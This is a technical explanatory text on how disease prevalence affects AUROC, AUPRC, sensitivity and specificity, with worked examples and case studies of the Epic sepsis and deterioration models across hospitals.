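Average precision is a common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. It multiplies each increase in sensitivity by the precision at the new cut-off and adds the results. For score A at 10% prevalence, the sum is 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.31 + 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.44. The last term comes from flagging everybody. The same calculation gives 0.83 at 50% prevalence and 0.10 at 1%. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.86 at all three prevalences.

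Connecting the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines overestimates the area under it, so *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses average precision. For Score A at 10% prevalence, straight lines would give 0.53 and average precision gives 0.44. The gap is large because the curve has few points, which can also happen with a points-based score that has few possible totals. The choice of method matters less for a learned model that gives nearly every patient a different probability, because its curve has many more points.

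### Dividing or subtracting the prevalence

The AUPRC expected by chance is the prevalence, so dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence shows how a score compares with chance. Within one dataset, a ratio above one can fairly be interpreted as the cancer study does, as a sign that true cases are more concentrated among the highest-ranked patients than chance would predict. The ratio does not work for comparing datasets, however, as score A shows.

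| Score A | 50% prevalence | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| AUPRC divided by prevalence | 1.7 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| AUPRC minus prevalence | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Rescaled so that useless = 0 and perfect = 1 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The ratio makes the same score look six times as good at 1% prevalence as at 50%. This is partly because a perfect score would have a ratio of 100 at 1% prevalence but only 2 at 50%. Precision also falls unevenly as prevalence falls. Dividing by prevalence would work if precision were proportional to prevalence at every cut-off, but it is close to proportional only where precision is low. Richardson and colleagues tried all three adjustments in their simulations, and none removed the effect of prevalence. They explain that the size of the effect depends on the shape of each score's curve, so no single correction can suit every score.

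It follows that an AUPRC and a prevalence are not enough to calculate the AUPRC at another prevalence. The calculation needs the curve.

### Redrawing the curve at a reference prevalence

With the curve in hand, the repair is straightforward. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence and reweight the false positives to match it. They call the result calibrated precision, though it has nothing to do with the calibration of predicted risks. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, then:

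adjusted precision = TP / (TP + k × FP)

k = odds of disease in the dataset / odds of disease at the reference prevalence

In the Yale admissions, the odds of disease were 46 to 954, and NEWS at a cut-off of 5 gave 39 true positives and 279 false positives per 1,000 admissions. At a reference prevalence of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so k is 0.048 / 0.111, or 0.43. Multiplying the 279 false positives by k gives 121, which raises precision from 12% to 39 / 160, or 24%. Repeating this at every cut-off gives a new precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the adjusted AUPRC.

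Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with the older method of discarding cases at random until the dataset has the desired prevalence. On a set of credit card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the formula's result was very close to the average of 1,000 random draws. Like every method that assumes that sensitivity and false positive rate stay fixed, the formula gives the right answer for another clinic only if the shift is pure.

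The choice of reference also affects which score performs better. Suppose score B has cut-offs with the same four sensitivities as score A, but with false positive rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. B gives more false positives than A among its highest-scoring patients and fewer among those with lower scores.

| | AUROC | AUPRC at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
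| Score B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

B has the higher AUPRC at 50% prevalence, the two scores are almost equal at 10%, and A has the higher AUPRC at 1%. The AUPRC ranking changed in much the same way in RARE25. This can happen only when the ROC curves cross, since otherwise one score has the higher precision at every sensitivity.

Adjusting to a reference prevalence of 50% estimates how the scores would do in a clinic where half the patients are ill, so it is not a neutral choice. On four datasets with prevalences below 1%, Siblini and colleagues found that model rankings based on the AUPRC adjusted to 50% were closer to those based on the AUROC than to those based on the original AUPRC. They advise choosing a realistic reference close to the prevalence of the task.

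### Plotting against prevalence

Brabec and colleagues avoid choosing a single reference prevalence. They plot precision against prevalence on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally far apart and readers can find the precision at their own clinic's prevalence. Each line describes only one cut-off, so for comparisons across all cut-offs they suggest plotting the AUPRC against prevalence. On such a plot, the lines for scores A and B would cross close to 10%, and readers would learn more from this than from one pair of AUPRC values. The plot also makes it harder for authors to pick the prevalence at which their own model outperforms the others, a misuse that Brabec and colleagues warn about.

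### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015), change both axes instead. They start from the rule that flags everybody, whose precision equals the prevalence and whose sensitivity is 100%. A score with precision or sensitivity below the prevalence has a lower F1 than this rule, so they set the zero of both axes at the prevalence:

precision gain = (precision − prevalence) / ((1 − prevalence) × precision)

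recall gain = (sensitivity − prevalence) / ((1 − prevalence) × sensitivity)

Precision gain and recall gain both equal 1 for a perfect score. Flach and Kull mainly wanted a valid way to average, because they consider the ordinary average of precision values meaningless. The area under their curve is directly related to the expected F1, and the baseline is the same line for every dataset.

The new curve still depends on prevalence, through recall gain. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity, which does not depend on prevalence. But at a sensitivity of 20%, recall gain is 0.56 if prevalence is 10% and 0.96 if prevalence is 1%. At 1% prevalence, sensitivities between 1% and 20% take up almost the whole horizontal axis, so the area under the curve mostly describes cut-offs that miss at least four in five ill patients, which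 few clinics would use. Siblini and colleagues find the area hardly usable for very rare outcomes because the values cluster near 1.

### The usual argument for AUPRC

Many authors advise using AUPRC instead of AUROC when an outcome is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 guide, gives the standard reason: AUROC can be misleading because the false positive rate divides false positives by the number of negative cases, which is large. Suppose score A is applied to 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 1%, at the cut-off where its sensitivity is 50% and its false positive rate is 5%. It finds 50 of the 100 ill patients and raises 495 false alarms. The 5% looks small on a ROC plot, but a doctor would see about ten false alarms for each correct one.

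In their well-known paper *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots of rare outcomes can mislead readers, who tend to interpret specificity in an intuitive but wrong way.

The advice to use AUPRC for imbalanced data is still common in 2026. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* says AUPRC is often more informative than AUROC for imbalanced clinical data. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* uses AUPRC as one of its main measures, partly because it penalises false positives more heavily.

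In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) support the criticism of AUROC with data on 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19. Their model predicted which patients would need dialysis or similar treatment for kidney failure; 9.5% did. Its AUROC was 0.928, but at a cut-off of 50% risk its precision was 54% and its sensitivity only 37%. They conclude that AUROC alone is not enough to evaluate such a model.

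That conclusion is right, but the figures don't show that the AUROC was too high. They imply a false positive rate of about 3% at this cut-off, which is strict for an outcome with a prevalence of 9.5%. A lower cut-off would find more of the patients with the outcome but produce more false alarms. When Ventura and colleagues rebalanced the training data, sensitivity rose and precision fell, while the AUROC barely changed. One would expect this if rebalancing mainly moved the model to a different point on nearly the same ROC curve.

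Richardson and colleagues argue, against the usual view, that a rare outcome cannot inflate AUROC if AUROC has the same value at every prevalence. AUPRC is lower for rare outcomes because precision is lower, so people who take AUPRC as the truth see AUROC as too optimistic. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. AUROC is meant to measure how well a model separates ill patients from well ones, and no value of it proves that a model is useful, whether the outcome is rare or common. They object that AUPRC mixes this separation with a hidden judgement about how much each kind of error matters, because it ignores true negatives, which are usually important in medicine.

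### How AUPRC weights mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved exactly how the two measures differ. Use each ill patient's score in turn as the cut-off, and record the false positive rate and the share of all patients flagged. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

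The second line follows from the definition of precision, which is 1 minus the share of flagged patients who are well. AUPRC therefore weights the false positive rate at each cut-off by the inverse of the flagging rate. At 10% prevalence, score A flags 2.45% of patients at its strictest cut-off and 54.5% at its loosest, so the weights are about 41 and 1.8. A given false positive rate counts 22 times as much against the score at the strictest cut-off as at the loosest.

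For example, six patients ranked from highest score to lowest might be well, ill, well, well, ill, well. Each ill patient ranks just below a well one, so the ranking has two mistakes that swapping adjacent patients would correct.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| After swapping the top two patients | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| After swapping the fourth and fifth | 0.625 | 0.50 |

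Either swap raises the AUROC by the same amount, but the one at the top raises the AUPRC five times as much as the other. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, AUROC gives all such corrections equal weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to those higher in the ranking. They conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter, not just on whether the outcome is rare. In early cancer screening, for example, the worst mistake is to give a low score to a patient who has cancer, and AUPRC gives such mistakes the least weight.

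The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank imperfect scores differently, but the same score maximizes both. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking patients by their true likelihood ratio gives the lowest false positive rate at every sensitivity. This ranking therefore also gives the highest precision at every sensitivity and the largest area under both curves.

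### Subgroups with different prevalences

The extra weight AUPRC gives to mistakes among high scores affects fairness. Patients from a low-prevalence group seldom get high scores, so most of the mistakes that weigh heavily on AUPRC involve patients from groups where the disease is more common. McDermott and colleagues prove this for an extreme case with two groups. If the model's predicted risks are perfectly calibrated in one group and that group's prevalence approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group.

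They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Starting from an AUROC of about 0.85, they repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved either the AUROC or the AUPRC of the whole dataset. Both groups improved together when they optimized for AUROC, but the higher-prevalence group gained far more when they optimized for AUPRC. In a more realistic version, where they chose the best of 15 random rearrangements at each step, optimizing for AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the lower-prevalence group.

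The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. As the difference in prevalence grew, selecting models by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly (rank correlation 0.905). That correlation comes from only a few comparisons, and the authors describe the effect as mild. Still, a hospital choosing between models for a mixed population has reason to check performance in each group separately.

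They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which discusses what the two curves can show but does not claim that the area under either is the better measure.

### What survives of the case for AUPRC

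AUROC does not show how many false alarms to expect, whereas precision at a realistic prevalence does. This part of the usual argument is correct, and some recent studies report the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves for that reason. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses AUROC to compare outcomes that differ in prevalence, and average precision to show whether true cases are concentrated among the highest-ranked patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* selects its model by average precision but warns that this measure is not comparable between datasets with different prevalences.

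AUPRC also has a legitimate use when only the top of the ranking matters. McDermott and colleagues recommend it when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Richardson and colleagues prefer a partial AUROC, the area up to a chosen false positive rate such as 10%, because it measures performance at the top of the ranking without depending on prevalence. In their antibody data, two models with full AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.87 differed by 0.07 in partial AUROC.

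A weakness of the partial AUROC is that the ranking of two scores can depend on the chosen limit for the false positive rate. Up to a rate of 5%, score A has the larger area (0.016 against 0.013), but up to 10%, score B is slightly ahead (0.045 against 0.044). Van Calster and colleagues object that there is no sound basis for fixing such a limit in advance, since the false positive rate a clinic can tolerate depends on prevalence and on the sensitivity it gets in return.

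Selecting models by AUROC may work better even when the goal is a high AUPRC. In Beam's simulations, AUROC usually distinguished two models of similar quality more reliably, because its chance variation was smaller relative to the real difference between them. AUPRC did better only when the models were excellent (an AUROC of 0.95) and prevalence was 20% or less. The simulations assumed bell-shaped score distributions, but Beam found a similar advantage for AUROC in records of hospital readmissions among patients with diabetes, where prevalence was 9%.

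*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas as measures for tasks that must limit the share of false alarms among flagged cases, and instead looks for the highest sensitivity within that limit. Suppose a hospital accepts at most three false alarms for each correct one, which means a precision of at least 25%. At 10% prevalence, the best qualifying cut-off finds 80% of ill patients with score A and 95% with score B. At 1% prevalence, score A can find only 20%, and none of score B's four cut-offs qualifies.

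## Why do sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also change in real patients?

Sensitivity, specificity, the likelihood ratio and the AUROC can all change when the distribution of scores changes among ill patients or among well patients. The calculations so far have assumed a pure prevalence shift, in which both distributions stay the same. Under that assumption, sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of a test, as textbooks often present them, while precision depends on who takes it.

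In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call this variation between groups of patients the spectrum effect. They argue that it is widespread because most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present and every test makes errors. Many older papers call it spectrum bias.

The effect can be strong enough to reverse the usual link between prevalence and precision. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned model built into the hospital record software of the US company Epic Systems. They used the same formula and the same cut-off of 25 for all 31,951 hospitalizations, then split the results by age. (The likelihood ratios are calculated from their figures.)

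| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 44 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Precision | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet precision was lower in the oldest group. If the youngest group's likelihood ratio had applied to the oldest, precision would have been more than 75%. But the model flagged 32% of patients without sepsis in the oldest group, compared with under 1% in the youngest. Longer stays may partly explain this, because they give a patient more chances to reach the cut-off. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so its figures are rough.

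### Disease as a point on a scale

Accuracy can change even if the test's measurement error is the same everywhere. Usher-Smith and colleagues show this with a simulation similar to one that Brenner and Gefeller published in 1997. Each person has a true value on some scale, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is 7 or more, the threshold for diabetes in millimoles per litre. The test measures the true value with a random error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the threshold. Raising everyone's true value increases the prevalence.

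The table shows this model's results when the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one third. These settings reproduce the 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity that Usher-Smith and colleagues report at 20% prevalence.

| | Average true value 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.3% | 20% | 50% |
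| Ill people less than 0.5 above the threshold | 73% | 55% | 38% |
| Well people less than 0.5 below it | 5% | 21% | 38% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 85% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 95% | 90% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 70 | 16 | 9 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When a disease is rare, most people who have it are only just over the threshold, so the test misses more of them. Hardly any people without it are near the threshold, so there are few false positives. As the population average rises and the disease becomes more common, more of the people with it are far above the threshold and more of those without it are just below. Sensitivity therefore rises and specificity falls.

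Someone who measured a likelihood ratio of 9 at 50% prevalence and used Bayes' rule to predict the test's precision at 2.3% prevalence would get 17%, far below the 62% that the model gives.

The scale can also be a person's true risk of a future illness. In England and Wales, for example, doctors were advised to consider statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. A risk score estimates that true risk with some error, and it will most often misclassify people whose risk is close to 10%.

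Accuracy in this kind of model depends on how the true values are distributed as well as on prevalence. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave the true values two separate peaks, one mostly of ill people and one mostly of well people, with few people in between. Prevalence was still 20%, but sensitivity was 98%, specificity was 99%, and the likelihood ratio was about six times as high as in the first simulation.

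### Severe cases and unsuitable controls

A study can produce two separate peaks by recruiting ill patients from a hospital and healthy people from elsewhere. Hospital patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where nearly every woman is either clearly pregnant or there to accompany someone who is. The test would look worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

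Their other example concerns a family doctor, Dr B, who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. About 10% of these patients have such an infection. One study of the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study, in the general population, found 72% and 92%. For 1,000 of Dr B's patients, these figures imply:

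| | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the hospital study | 97 | 27 | 78% |
| Using the population study | 72 | 72 | 50% |

Both rows use the correct prevalence of 10%. The hospital study still overstates precision by 28 percentage points because its infected patients were easy to recognise and its controls had sought care for bone and joint problems rather than a cough.

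Controls can also resemble the cases too closely. General practitioners refer patients who look ill, so patients at a specialist clinic who don't have the target disease often have another disease that affects the same test. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure. Suppose a cut-off flags 40% of patients who have kidney failure but not heart failure, and 5% of patients with neither. If a tenth of a general practice's patients without heart failure have kidney failure, the false positive rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%, so specificity is 91.5%. If half of a hospital clinic's patients without heart failure have kidney failure, the false positive rate is 22.5% and specificity is 77.5%.

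Referral can therefore raise or lower the AUROC, since severe cases make the two groups easier to separate and ill controls make them harder. Other patient characteristics also affect test performance. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study by Moons and others of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but 3.8 in those with higher pressure.

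### Errors in the reference diagnosis

*Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, by Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, distinguishes real reasons for a test's accuracy to vary with prevalence from artefactual ones. Investigators measure accuracy against a reference diagnosis, their best available way of deciding who has the disease. An imperfect reference diagnosis can create an artefact by making the measured accuracy change with prevalence while the test's true accuracy stays the same.

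Suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference diagnosis finds 90% of ill people and wrongly labels 4% of well people as ill, and its errors are unrelated to the test's. Among 10,000 people with a true prevalence of 5%, 500 are ill and 9,500 are well. The reference labels 830 people as ill, of whom 450 are ill and 380 are well. The test flags 405 of the 450 and 38 of the 380, so its measured sensitivity is 443 / 830, or 53%.

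| True prevalence | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 443 / 830 = 53% | 8,213 / 9,170 = 90% |
| 50% | 4,070 / 4,700 = 87% | 4,370 / 5,300 = 82% |

At 5% prevalence, nearly half of the people the reference labels ill are actually well, compared with hardly any at 50%. Each time the test correctly gives one of these people a negative result, it is counted as a missed case. Measured sensitivity rises with prevalence and measured specificity falls, as in the glucose model, but here nobody's true condition is borderline. If the test and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, the measured figures can be too high instead.

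### Evidence from thousands of studies

The largest analysis of this question, published in 2023, used 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine. It excluded case-control studies, where the prevalence may not reflect any real population. The studies in each meta-analysis were divided into quarters by prevalence. Sensitivity was higher in the highest-prevalence quarter than in the lowest (odds ratio 1.47), and specificity was lower (odds ratio 0.47).

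An odds ratio multiplies odds, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting value. A sensitivity of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.47 gives 5.88, and 5.88 / 6.88 is 85%. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in the lowest quarter, the published odds ratios imply:

| Quarter of prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
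| Lowest | 80% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Second | 82% | 75% | 3.3 |
| Third | 84% | 72% | 3.0 |
| Highest | 85% | 65% | 2.5 |

As prevalence rises, specificity falls by 15 percentage points while sensitivity rises by only 5. A looser cut-off could explain part of this, since it lowers specificity and raises sensitivity, and what doctors count as abnormal on a scan or physical examination could well vary between clinics. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because moving the cut-off along a typical ROC curve leaves the odds of a correct result in ill patients, multiplied by the same odds in well patients, roughly constant. Here that product falls from 4 × 4 = 16 to 5.88 × 1.88 = 11, which suggests that the tests also separated ill patients from well ones less clearly where prevalence was high.

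These changes partly offset the effect of prevalence on precision. If the lowest quarter had a prevalence of 10% and the highest 40%, the precision of a test with a fixed sensitivity and specificity of 80% would rise from 31% to 73%. With the figures in the table, precision would reach only 62%.

*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), an earlier and much smaller analysis, found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in only eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Usher-Smith and colleagues put the fall in specificity at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point of prevalence, so a rise in prevalence from 10% to 40% would lower specificity by 3 to 15 points. The larger analysis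 also found lower specificity at higher prevalence. The change in sensitivity is smaller, and 23 meta-analyses may have been too few to detect it.

### What prevalence stands in for

Prevalence itself may not cause any of these changes, since a shift in prevalence alone leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Leeflang and colleagues interpret their own results this way, and think it likely that other factors, such as disease severity, affect both prevalence and accuracy.

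The objection is mostly right. The 2023 analysis adjusted for medical specialty, type of test, setting and risk of bias, but not for how ill the patients were. Its odds ratios therefore describe how studies with different prevalences tend to differ, not what will happen at one clinic when its prevalence changes. An imperfect reference diagnosis is an exception. In the example above, the measured figures changed purely because the prevalence did, since the kinds of patients and the errors stayed the same.

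No formula can therefore correct sensitivity or specificity from prevalence alone, as the two simulations at 20% prevalence also show. The cause of the shift determines which figures should stay the same. Prevalence is still a useful warning sign. Leeflang and colleagues advise clinicians to use it to find the studies that most closely match their own situation, since severity and similar factors may be hard to identify. But only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews in the 2023 analysis discussed the spectrum effect, and only 7 compared subgroups with different prevalences.

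### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how hard it is to separate these causes in practice. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its learned weights were fixed, so every hospital used the same formula. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and in 2021 reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and precision 12%, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

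A pure prevalence shift could not have lowered the AUROC. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports a different explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US government agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

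Prevalence does help explain a difference in precision between two Michigan studies. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model at the same hospital on 77,582 hospitalizations, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.62, but precision at the cut-off of 6 was 8%, compared with 12% in the first study. The first study's likelihood ratio was 0.33 / 0.17, or 1.9. At a prevalence of 4.9%, that ratio gives a precision of about 9%, so the lower prevalence accounts for most of the difference.

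### Timing and definition

Kamran and colleagues also measured the effect of timing by taking each patient's highest score up to each of three moments in the same hospitalizations. The likelihood ratios are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 3.7 |
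| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |

Changing only the timing of the predictions, with the same patients and prevalence, moved the AUROC from very good to slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant blood tests before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used such orders as inputs, so it could score well by detecting that a clinician already suspected sepsis. Early predictions are also based on less information, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

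Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by testing version 2 on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 (prevalence 2.9%), 0.85 for the public health definition (2.0%) and 0.94 for the one based on hospital quality reporting (1.2%). The AUROC was lowest at the middle prevalence, so the differences must come mainly from which patients meet each definition and what onset time it gives them. The gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest AUROC is about half the gap between Epic's upper figure for version 1 and the Michigan result.

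### Hospitals with sicker patients

Definition and timing are less likely to explain differences between hospitals within a single study. Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), using more than 800,000 encounters and the first version of the model. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from them:

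| Hospital | C | I | G | H | F | D | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The model did worse where sepsis was more common. The correlation between the two rows is −0.80, but without hospitals A and B it is only −0.21, which is negligible for seven hospitals. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of prevalence, cancer and other illness, since all three were associated with worse performance.

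Dutta and colleagues' data support this explanation because they come from one health system with one locally trained model. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.95 among emergency patients triaged as less urgent, of whom 0.1% had sepsis. It was 0.88 among urgent patients (1.8% with sepsis), 0.86 among emergent ones (5.0%) and 0.74 among those needing immediate care (18.2%). For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to "risk compression". In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal vital signs or blood results, so patients without sepsis score almost as high as those with it.

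The overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore depends partly on easy comparisons. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients were seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that evaluated the same model only on admitted patients would report a higher prevalence and a much lower AUROC.

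The Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, shows the same pattern. Patel and colleagues list its AUROC at the seven Yale campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied. It was 0.85 at the campus where 1.3% of admissions went to intensive care and 0.72 at the one where 5.5% did. Across all seven campuses, the correlation between AUROC and the share of admissions that went to intensive care was −0.88.

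But a higher prevalence does not always mean a lower AUROC. In another study in the same review, at the University of Michigan, the index had an AUROC of 0.80 both in patients with COVID-19 and in other patients, even though 20.6% of those with COVID-19 deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others.

### The record in 2026

Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first sepsis model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. They estimate that 99.7% of the variation between sites was due to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor estimate for any single hospital. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can adapt to local data.

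Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. They set a separate cut-off at each site to give 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
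| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Predictions per patient (median) | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but large differences between sites remained even after local tuning. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's prevalence but higher precision. Its precision would have been about 6% with Michigan's likelihood ratio of 3.5, but its own ratio was about 15.

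Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. The two lower AUROCs came from specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex, stayed longer and more often developed sepsis after arrival. Longer stays also gave patients without sepsis more chances to trigger a false alarm. Longer stays can't be the only reason, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately over a four-hour period (0.75, against 0.82 to 0.86 elsewhere).

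Timing mattered less than it had for version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop when they stopped counting scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. Stopping at the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this restriction also changed which patients they were comparing.

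Fixed scores have the same problem and cannot adapt to a new setting. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, published in June 2026, compared nine services within one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables differed significantly between episodes with and without sepsis, versus 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may be due to the number of patients in each service, since small differences are harder to detect in small groups. Even so, the fixed scores were worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in services where their inputs were less informative, while the learned models performed more consistently. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

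## Should discrimination or calibration be expected to hold?

At a new hospital, a model's discrimination (how clearly it separates ill patients from well ones) or its calibration (how accurate its predicted risks are) may hold while the other worsens. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that which one to expect to hold depends on whether the disease causes the findings or the findings cause the outcome.

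### Causes and effects

Discrimination depends on how often each finding occurs in patients with and without the disease, while calibration depends on how often patients with a given finding have the disease. Bayes' rule links the two, because the odds of disease after a finding equal its likelihood ratio times the odds before it. If prevalence differs between two hospitals, either the likelihood ratios or the odds after a finding must also differ. A change in prevalence must therefore change discrimination, calibration or both.

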